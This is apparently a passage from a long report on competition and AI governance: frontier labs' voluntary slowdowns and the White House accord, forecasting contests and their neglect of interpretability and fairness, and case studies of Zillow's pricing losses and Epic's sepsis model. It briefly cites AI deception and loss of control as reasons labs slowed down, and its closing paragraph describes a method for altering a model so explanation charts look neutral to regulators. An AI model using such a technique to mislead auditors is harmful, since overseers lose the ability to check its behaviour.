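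Amodei promised less in his essays than some headlines suggested. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to an employee's. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and had at many points given up revenue or part of its lead. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

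The February decision therefore still stands after the November delay. Anthropic gave up a rule that could have forced it to stop. It can still choose to slow down, but it can also change its mind without breaking a promise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the labs for letting outside evaluators in, but says they have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect from competitors. Evaluators who can't see how a lab trains its models have to rely on the lab's own account of how careful it is.

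Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in them. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits this account. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then race to build more powerful AI as well as to improve their practices, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

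Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Nothing shows that Google sped up because OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down. But OpenAI describes this worry in *People must remain in control of the future*, saying that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs meet comparable standards.

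### Agreements to slow down together

If each company would slow down only when its rivals did, the obvious remedy is a common rule. In their July 2026 statement, lab employees called for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, including development carried out by AI systems. Their request assumes that a lab cannot trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

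On 29 September, six company leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats
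- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder. No Chinese developer took part.

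Common audits could stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping checks, provided the auditors are strict and every serious competitor takes part. But the accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan's model predicts that labs would keep racing under it. At the signing, Trump said that the contest over superintelligence would have a winner, a loser and probably no second place. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, describes independent audits as "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make firm public commitments. Mills also reports concerns about the auditors' independence, including some evaluators' close ties to the industry and investors and funders who support both.

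Amodei's November proposals go further and would be compulsory. They cover five areas:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each frontier lab.
- A newly trained model could not help to build the next one until a waiting period of 60 to 90 days had passed, and an agency could extend that period.
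- A lab could not train or release models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic has a voluntary waiting period of only 14 days, and it exempts safety research. The company is asking for a law that would make everyone wait at least four times as long. That is what one would expect if competition makes a longer wait too damaging for any single lab, and the 14 days are a rough measure of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait alone.

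Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so Amodei's September plan included asking the government for help with agreements on the pace of AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to start on safety. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI later proposed that labs pass agreed safety tests each time their models reach a new level of capability. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and published its own figures even though they could help competitors.

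### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint. He wrote that only the frontier labs can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the leading companies would write the rules and shut others out.

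Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the antitrust waiver in particular. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes his argument that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned in Tom's Hardware of a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing suspicious because cheaper Chinese models were beginning to take customers from American companies. Unlike Gomez and Le Pogam, who have commercial interests of their own, von Thun and Loke do not sell AI, and both accept that the companies' safety worries are genuine.

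A profit motive does not show that the companies are acting in bad faith. If competition is the problem, a common rule should raise their profits, as it would for the two firms in the earlier example, so we should expect them to ask for one. The risk to the public comes from the rule's other effects. A rule that requires labs to test their models keeps them competing on price and quality, but an agreement on how quickly to improve products could also protect them from newcomers.

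Amodei's positions partly support the critics. He backs three bills meant to restrain Chinese AI development, which would also weaken his company's cheapest competitors. But he opposes using federal law to override stricter state laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a new law to shield companies from lawsuits, though a company interested only in keeping its costs down would want both protections.

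### What fairness gains

The companies slowed down because of hacking, deception and loss of control. The accord covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says the government should be able to stop the release of models with a significant risk of "catastrophic harm". The harm from a hiring tool that unfairly rejects a tenth of the applicants from one ethnic group would fall far short of that threshold.

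Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists interpretability, alignment, testing and better operations as areas where Amodei wants companies to use the extra time, but not fairness. Staff changes follow the same pattern. The teams that Twitter, Microsoft and Meta cut in 2022 and 2023 had worked on bias and other harms to users, while Anthropic's transfers in 2026 went to alignment, security and monitoring. The new safety jobs therefore do not replace the old ones, and they may compete with fairness work for money and computing power.

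Extra time helps fairness only if it comes at the right stage. Six more weeks would help a tester who receives a speech recognition program two days before launch, but Anthropic's delay comes before pretraining, when there is no model to test. Its pause on general releases could help if the company assigns someone to check for bias during the pause.

Outside evaluators might also find unfair treatment if their contracts allowed them to look for it. They could read internal test results and usage records, which most fairness researchers never see. At present their main job is to verify safety commitments, so if a lab never promised to test for bias, they would have no commitment on bias to check.

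Two of Amodei's conditions for a federal law may help fairness more than his five main proposals do. He wants companies to remain liable when their lack of reasonable care harms someone, and states to be free to go beyond federal rules in most areas. A rejected job applicant could still sue over a biased tool, and a state could still require companies to test for bias.

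## Forecasting research and forecasting contests

Many entrants in forecasting contests have no product to sell. They all work on the same data, competing for a place in a ranking and sometimes a modest prize. This makes it easier to separate the influence of prestige from that of customers and investors. Organisers also publish the scoring rule in advance, so anyone can see which qualities entrants had reason to work on.

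### Building and scoring a forecast

A forecasting method turns past records into a prediction. The naive method repeats the latest value. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so it predicts that a shop will sell as much bread this Saturday as last Saturday. Exponential smoothing keeps a running average that gives recent values more weight. If the average is 100 loaves a day, the shop sells 120 today, and today's sales have a weight of 0.3, then the new average, which is also tomorrow's forecast, is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106 loaves. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It can learn from thousands of products at once and account for prices, holidays and promotions, but nobody can follow hundreds of combined trees as easily as a running average.

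A flexible method may learn chance patterns in past data that will not recur, which forecasters call overfitting. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe exponential smoothing and other simple methods as less prone to it. Developers guard against overfitting by fitting a method to older data and testing it on held-back recent data. Contest organisers withhold the most recent data from entrants. Kaggle, an online platform for data science contests, shows a leaderboard during a contest but bases the final ranking on data that no entrant has seen.

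The best-known contests are the M contests, named after Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia. Hyndman (2019) recalls in *A Brief History of Forecasting Competitions* that such contests were controversial at first. Seven people took part in the first M contest in 1981, and 8,229 took part in M5 in 2020.

| Contest | Task | Accuracy score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
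| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series, mainly from business | Two error measures, averaged | Separate ranking of 95% ranges |
| M5 (2020) | Daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart shops | Squared errors, weighted by dollar sales | Separate contest |
| M6 (2022–23) | Relative returns of 100 shares and funds | Probability score | Part of the same score |
| Six Kaggle contests (2014–18) | Shop sales, restaurant visits and web traffic | A different error measure in most contests | None |

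Every contest in the table scored accuracy, but not all scored uncertainty. Before M4, Hyndman proposed that entrants submit the probability of every possible outcome. Makridakis, in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, replied that this would have excluded more than 95% of methods. M4 instead invited entrants to submit ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the organisers reported how far each method's actual rate was from that target.

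M6 went further by asking entrants to give, for each of 100 assets, the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the group. The score is the average squared difference between the running totals of these probabilities, added from the bottom fifth up, and the corresponding totals for the actual outcome, so lower is better. An entrant who gives every fifth a 20% chance scores 0.16 on average. One who is certain that an asset will finish in the top fifth scores 0 if it does, but 0.8 if it finishes in the bottom fifth. The score therefore penalizes entrants who overstate their confidence, unlike the language-model leaderboards that reward guessing.

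M6 also asked entrants to make simulated investments in the same assets. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, found no clear link between forecasting and investment performance. On average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. A high forecasting rank may therefore be a poor guide to how well people will use the forecast.

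None of these rankings took into account whether people could understand a method or whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, list ten things organisers should decide when designing a contest, from the length of the forecast to the choice of benchmarks, but interpretability and fairness are not among them. The paper does urge organisers to study when each method works well instead of only naming winners, partly because this would help people understand opaque methods.

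### What an average hides

Suppose a health agency forecasts how many vaccine doses two districts will need and sends each district that number. Each needs 100, but the forecasts are 110 for the first and 90 for the second. The average signed error is zero and the total of 200 is correct, but the second district is 10 doses short of the 100 it needs.

Contest organisers avoid this cancellation by squaring the errors or ignoring their signs. But a surplus then scores the same as a shortage of equal size, and a shortage scores the same in either district.

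| Forecast for first district | Forecast for second district | Average signed error | Average absolute error | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 in the second district |
| 90 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 10 in the first district |
| 110 | 110 | +10 | 10 | None |
| 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 | 10 in each district |

A method that produced the first row every week would leave the second district 100 doses short over ten weeks and the first district never short. A method that alternated between the first two rows would leave each district 50 short. Both methods have the same average absolute error and average squared error, so a contest would rank them equally. Calculating the signed error for each district would show the difference. That takes a few lines of code, so technical difficulty can't explain why contests leave it out.

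Weights can make the problem worse. For each M5 series, the organisers divided the forecast's average squared error by the average squared day-to-day change in past sales, then took the square root. If a product's sales usually change by 10 units a day and the forecast is off by 5 units each day, the score is 0.5. They then weighted the scores by dollar sales, because a retailer cares most about the products that bring in most of its revenue.

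If a shop in a rich area takes three times as much money as one in a poor area, its score gets three times the weight. A method that scores 0.5 in the rich area and 2 in the poor one then gets 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.875 overall. Because lower scores are better, it beats a method that scores 1 in both areas, despite doing twice as badly for the poorer customers. The M5 data marked the days when shops accepted payment with SNAP, a federal food benefit for low-income households. Entrants could use this to improve their forecasts, but the score did not show whether the forecasts were worse on those days.

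### Are small gains worth the complexity?

Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six Kaggle contests and compared the first- and fiftieth-place entries with the naive and seasonal naive methods. The table shows how much lower each entry's error was than that of the better simple method, which was the seasonal naive method in every contest except Wikipedia's.

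| Contest | First place | Fiftieth place |
|---|---|---|
| Rossmann (drugstore sales) | 74% | 71% |
| Corporación Favorita (grocery sales) | 60% | 59% |
| Walmart, sales in stormy weather | 30% | 25% |
| Walmart, store sales | 27% | 11% |
| Recruit (restaurant visits) | 27% | 25% |
| Wikipedia (page views) | 27% | 18% |

Their discussion puts the top entries' gains at 20% to 74%, although no winner in the table gained less than 27%. In four of the six contests, the winner's extra effort added only one to five percentage points over the entry in fiftieth place.

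Michael Gilliland of the software company SAS concluded that the improvements from machine learning in the M4 contest were too small to justify its use in practice. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*, his method was close to 10% more accurate than a benchmark that combined simple methods. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) puts computing time at 12 seconds for the naive method and at 6 and 32 days for the top two. SAS's *Changing the paradigm for business forecasting (Part 4 of 12)* (2016) also warns that managers may be less willing to use a forecast if they can't understand how a method produced it.

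Bojer and Meldgaard replied that the gains on Kaggle were large enough for companies to seriously consider complex methods for daily and weekly forecasts. They conceded that the winning entries were unlikely to offer the best balance of accuracy and complexity. In the Rossmann contest, for example, the winner's combination of models was only about 5% better than the best single model in it. They also pointed out that simple methods have hidden labour costs, because these methods cannot accurately predict the effect of a promotion and retailers pay staff to adjust the forecasts by hand.

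Forecasting may also need less computing than the M4 running times suggest. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, timed two methods on weekly retail data. Exponential smoothing took about 30 milliseconds per product, while a neural network took an hour to train and then about 100 milliseconds per product. At those speeds, forecasting 100,000 products would take 50 minutes with exponential smoothing and just under four hours with the neural network, including training.

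Bojer and Meldgaard's reply is weaker than its largest percentages suggest, because the naive methods are easy to beat. The Rossmann winner's error was 74% lower than the seasonal naive method's, but only 31% lower than that of a simple rule that predicted median sales for the same shop, weekday, year and promotion status. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that the fifty best teams improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for Walmart's total sales but by only 3% for individual products.

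A more accurate forecast may not change what a shop orders. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) gives the example of a product that sells three units in a week. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the shelf is empty and the product comes in packs of eight, the shop orders one pack either way. Only 18% of the 929 products Kolassa examined at a European retailer came in packs of one. Accuracy matters more during promotions, when a shop sells far more than one pack.

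Gilliland and Kolassa both work for companies that sell business software, so neither is a disinterested critic. But they are right that contest rankings ignore complexity. An entrant who gives up 1% of accuracy for a method that is ten times simpler falls in the ranking and gets no credit for the simplicity.

### What readable forecasts cost in accuracy

A readable method is sometimes more accurate than an opaque one. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, discuss a study of flu in which a simple rule based on the most recent figure predicted better than Google Flu Trends, an opaque system. In the Walmart store sales contest, the third-place entry averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for holidays, growth and warm days, and had an error only 4% higher than the winner's. A gap this small matters much more in a contest than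 in a shop. In M5, a score 4% worse than the winner's would have come sixth, one place outside the prizes.

*Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (Feddersen and Cleophas, 2024) presents a neural network designed to be easier to interpret because it builds each forecast as a sum. It might start from a usual level of 100 sales, add 20 because it is Saturday, add 35 for a promotion and subtract 10 for a holiday, giving 145. The user puts the causes in order, and each effect can depend on the causes before it but not on those after it. If the order is weekday, promotion, holiday, a promotion can have a bigger effect on a Saturday than on a Tuesday, but the weekday effect does not depend on promotions.

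Feddersen and Cleophas compared this model with exponential smoothing and with the Temporal Fusion Transformer, an advanced neural network that is much harder to interpret. The table gives the average percentage error, measured by sMAPE.

| Sales data | Readable network | Opaque network | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 29.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Medium-sized retailer | 41.4% | 40.7% | 54.1% |
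| Corporación Favorita | 20.2% | 19.1% | 26.1% |

The readable network was about 4% better than the opaque one on the Walmart data, 2% worse at the medium-sized retailer and 6% worse on the Favorita data. Its training time was between a third and about half of the opaque network's. These results are consistent with Rudin's view that readable models can often match opaque ones on structured data.

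The evidence is limited because Feddersen and Cleophas tested only products that sold steadily and in large numbers, which left 701 combinations of product and shop, and did not tune either network extensively. The readable network sometimes did badly after sudden changes in sales. It is also only partly readable, because a manager can see that it added 35 sales for a promotion, but an opaque network calculated that number.

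Simpler methods can mislead too. Januschowski and colleagues note that forecasters often transform the data before fitting a model, for example by removing seasonal patterns, so a model that is easy to read may have inputs that are not. Kolassa still regards explanations as essential in practice, because a company that makes millions of forecasts a day will get some badly wrong and receive complaints. If the forecaster can answer only that the computer produced the number, staff may stop trusting the system and make their own forecasts.

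### Pretrained models and weak comparisons

Entrants in M4 and M5 had to fit their models to the contest data. Technology companies have since released large pretrained forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. These models learn general patterns from a very large collection of time series and can then forecast a new one without further training. A small charity that cannot afford to develop its own model could use one to predict demand at its food banks. But anyone who wants to know why the model predicts a busy week will usually need a separate explanation tool.

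Developers compare these models on public leaderboards, such as Salesforce's GIFT-Eval. The comparison is fair only if the models were not trained on the answers. For example, M5's answers have been public since 2020, so a pretrained model may have been trained on Walmart's actual sales for June 2016, a problem known as data leakage. Removing the Walmart records might not be enough, because other records from the same weeks could still reveal events that affected sales.

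M6 avoided the problem by having teams forecast months that had not happened yet. But live contests are hard to sustain. M6 had 226 teams by the end, but only 63 sent in new forecasts for the last round. The organisers reused the other teams' earlier forecasts.

The choice of benchmark can also exaggerate progress. In M5, 48% of teams beat the naive method, 36% beat the seasonal naive method and only 7.5% beat exponential smoothing. A developer who reported only the first comparison would make an ordinary method look impressive. Rankings depend on the data too. Feddersen and Cleophas's readable network, for example, came first on the Walmart data and second on Favorita's. Kolassa suspects that simple methods did well in M5 partly because Walmart relies on steady low prices rather than promotions. Januschowski and colleagues warn that researchers who depend on a few standard benchmarks may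 end up with methods that suit only those benchmarks.

### Prestige without customers

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won M5 with 220 models, averaging six of them for each product in each shop. Im had no market share to defend, and the first prize was $25,000. The scoring rule alone was enough to make this complexity worthwhile. The best entries from students and amateurs, who had nothing to sell, were as opaque as those from professionals, which suggests that commercial rivalry is not the main cause of the neglect of interpretability.

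Rankings may also encourage risk-taking. Kolassa notes that entrants gain little by moving from 50th place to 20th but a lot by reaching the top ten. This gives them reason to submit more variable forecasts, which are more likely to do either very well or very badly. A shop that restocks every week would prefer a steadier method.

Commercial secrecy also limited disclosure. M5's rules required winners to publish their code, except for companies that sold forecasting services and teams that claimed their software was proprietary. Those entrants only had to show the organisers how their methods worked. Secrecy was not confined to companies, though. The organisers tried to contact at least the top 50 teams but could obtain descriptions of only 17 methods.

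In ordinary business, customers can push suppliers to make their systems interpretable. Kolassa cites retailers who name explainability as a key requirement of a forecasting system, and a supplier that ignored them could lose sales. Contest entrants have no such customers, so in forecasting research prestige looks like a more direct cause of the neglect of interpretability than commercial rivalry. The two are harder to separate on the leaderboards for pretrained models, because a company can use a high rank to promote its products.

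Contest results alone cannot measure crowding out. A better test would randomly assign entrants to a ranked contest or to a fixed payment for the same task, then compare how readable their methods were and how evenly their errors were distributed. Organisers could also run a second ranking for readable methods only. If its winners scored within a few percent of the main ranking's winners, the scoring rule would explain opaque entries better than technical difficulty would.

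### How contests expose weak methods

Contests have also made forecasting more reliable. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) recall that in the early contests simple methods were more accurate than sophisticated statistical ones, which researchers had not expected. In the M4 contest, all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a combination of three simple methods. Without these results, a company relying on theory or marketing might have bought one of the less accurate methods.

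Contests have also shown that most forecasting methods underestimate uncertainty. Their ranges are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than it should. The two most accurate methods in the M4 contest also got their 95% ranges about right, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Many teams in the M5 contest failed to choose their own best forecasts. Each team had to choose one set of forecasts for the final ranking, and 415 teams beat exponential smoothing. If every team had chosen its best submission, 672 would have done so. The teams' own tests had probably misled them. A company's tests might mislead it in the same way before a launch, and the company often finds this out only after customers have started to rely on the forecasts.

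These benefits depend on how many conditions a contest covers. M5's organisers judged every method on the same 28 days in 2016, so a method that happened to suit those weeks could do well. M6 had 12 rounds. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark over the whole year, but only three beat it every month.

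## Forecasting systems in commercial and public use

Companies and public agencies have to act on their forecasts, whereas a forecasting contest ends once the organisers publish the ranking. The people affected may never see the forecasts. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) asked 21 experts how forecasts can cause harm. Five were academics, and the other 16 worked in fields such as retail, health, humanitarian aid and software.

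### Harms that few people study

| Category of harm | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Injury | Poor forecasts of contraceptive demand leave women without protection |
| Denial of important services | An imperfect map of poverty sends aid to the wrong people |
| Infringement of human rights | A government uses a forecast of protests to suppress them in advance |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | A poll convinces voters that the result is certain, so they stay at home |

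The four categories come from a Microsoft framework for technology in general, which the researchers also gave to the language model that helped them sort the transcripts. The interviews therefore give examples of each harm but don't show that these are the right categories or how often each harm happens.

Accurate forecasts can cause harm too. A good forecast of where families will flee during a war helps aid agencies reach them, but it can also help an army attack them. Contest scores cannot reflect this, because they measure only how close a forecast came to the outcome.

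Rostami-Tabar and colleagues tentatively suggest several reasons why these harms go unstudied. Organisations make forecasts in private. Forecasts usually concern totals rather than named individuals, so each person bears little of the harm and has little reason to complain. They also use less personal data than other prediction systems, so they may attract less attention from regulators, and journalists rarely write about them. The researchers do not list competition as a reason, but it may contribute to the secrecy, since a retailer's demand forecasts would be useful to its competitors.

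The researchers also draw ten proposals from the interviews. Forecasters should fit each forecast to the decision it serves, publish a "model card" describing its data and limits, state the uncertainty, and ask users what happened afterwards. They should also prefer simple models where possible, compare complex ones with simpler methods, audit for bias, consider how others might misuse a forecast, control who can see it, and concentrate on high-stakes uses. Some of these proposals can conflict, since restricting access makes a forecast harder for outsiders to check, which a model card is meant to make easier.

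Forecasting needs new measures of fairness, because most research on fair machine learning deals with yes-or-no predictions. With those, a developer can compare how often a system correctly identifies qualified applicants in each group. That comparison doesn't work for a forecast of vaccine demand, which predicts a quantity. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest looking at how mean error, the average signed error in the earlier two-district example, is distributed across society.

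Comparing mean error across districts still requires a choice between absolute and relative error. If a district that needs 100 doses and one that needs 1,000 are each 10 short, their absolute errors are equal, but the smaller district lacks 10% of its doses and the larger only 1%. The researchers add that there may be good reasons to distribute errors unevenly, such as making up for past injustice.

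### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, which runs US property websites, began buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business paid owners in cash, renovated the houses and resold them for a small profit, so it had to forecast each house's resale price. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032. It lost about $304 million because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. Bisnow reports that Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter. In November 2021, Zillow closed the business and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400.

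Zillow blamed the end of its home-buying business partly on its forecasts, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The company said its errors, in both directions, were much larger than it had modelled as possible. In half a year, it went from making a profit of roughly 6% per house to expecting a loss of 5% to 7%. It also said that expanding the business would have taken more capital than it wanted to commit.

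Investors who sued Zillow give a different account, summarised in the court rulings in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). By early 2021 Zillow Offers was falling behind its rivals, and it launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Until then, an algorithm and specialist analysts had set the offers. Under Project Ketchup, the investors allege, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. A 7% price increase would be enough to wipe out a 6% profit. Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand explained the growth.

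The investors also allege that Zillow cut the scope of its renovations and what it paid contractors. Many contractors then took less work or none, and unsold houses piled up. The forecasts were therefore only part of the problem, because a house that waits months for repairs can lose value if the market falls.

Evidence from outside the lawsuit supports the claim about rivals. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting held when Zillow Offers was earning more than expected but buying too few homes to meet its annual target and trailing its main competitor, Opendoor. "This is code red," a senior vice president told the meeting, according to someone who attended. Fortune (2021) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 homes that Zillow was trying to sell. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the homes had appreciated by 27% a year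 since their previous sale, while prices in the city had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. Homes still on the market may have been Zillow's worst purchases, so this sample could exaggerate the overpayment.

But rivals did not force Zillow to keep buying. Bisnow reports that Opendoor and Offerpad began to reduce their purchases that summer because they were wary of predicting the market. Zillow also disputes the reason for the higher offers. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear its appeal, describes them as manual adjustments to make the algorithm more accurate. The Court declined on 5 October 2026, according to WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), so the investors can continue to sue as a group. The rulings so far address only that question, and no trial has tested the investors' account.

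Many of the people Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed thought that managers who override a forecast usually do more harm than good. The researchers suggest that organisations record each override and later compare it and the original forecast with the outcome. For Zillow, this would mean comparing the algorithm's price, the price it paid and the price it received for each house. If the algorithm's prices were close to the sale prices, the decision to chase Opendoor caused most of the loss. If they were also far too high, Zillow would have lost money even without Project Ketchup.

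Competition is well documented as a motive in Zillow's case, but not as the cause of the whole loss. The case is also unusual because the company's mistake hurt the company itself. Shareholders lost money and staff lost their jobs, while the people who sold their houses to Zillow at inflated prices gained. This may be why the business closed within months, whereas errors that harm outsiders can last much longer.

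### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

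Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it identified, and it flagged only 183 people with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

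The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two scores. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had counted the illness as starting when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, attributed the difference to the definition of sepsis, not to a calculation error by Epic.

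The first version was a logistic regression, a type of model that people can read, but like COMPAS it was proprietary. In 2022 Epic released a second version built from gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to read, and let each hospital system retrain it on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert level in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

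| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Here the less interpretable model was clearly more reliable, although better training data and local retraining may explain much of the gain. It still produced many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. The model also gives no dependable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the test.

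Wong, Currey and colleagues also audited the new version for fairness. Its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but they found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity made it much better or worse for any group. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, reached a similar result using data from 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. On the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether one group's cases fall below the alert level more often than another's.

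Dutta and colleagues also show that a model's overall score can hide weaker performance on harder cases. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, in whom sepsis is harder to identify, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, so a seller could advertise higher accuracy by choosing a different definition.

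The evidence that competition caused these problems is thin. The health news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the sepsis model saves lives and cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one hospital group that used it. The incentive programme continues. A Louisiana health system received a $755,000 grant for adopting Epic's recommended practices and newest features, according to the same publication's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

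These payments show that Epic wanted hospitals to use its products, but not that pressure from a rival made it rush. The University of Michigan put Epic's share of US hospitals and health systems at 56%, and hospitals that already keep their records with Epic have an obvious reason to use its model. Too little competition may therefore explain the poor first version better than too much. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. More of them would probably have switched if it were easy to do so.

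Epic improved the model after independent researchers exposed its weaknesses, but such tests are slow to appear. The Michigan study came about three years after the first version's release, and the four-system study more than three years after the second's. US rules currently require suppliers of predictive health software to give hospitals a model card, which the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares to a nutrition label. The federal office that wrote the requirement has proposed removing it to reduce the burden on developers (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Without the cards, hospitals would have even less information about a model before paying for their own tests.

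### Explanations of insurance prices

Insurers forecast how much each customer will claim and set prices accordingly. Regulators often want to know whether a model treats some customers unfairly, and insurers may answer with a partial dependence plot, a chart of how the average prediction changes with one factor. In a Wharton article, Huang and Hooker describe a method they worked on with Xi Xin for altering a model so that this chart looks neutral while nearly every real customer's prediction stays the same.

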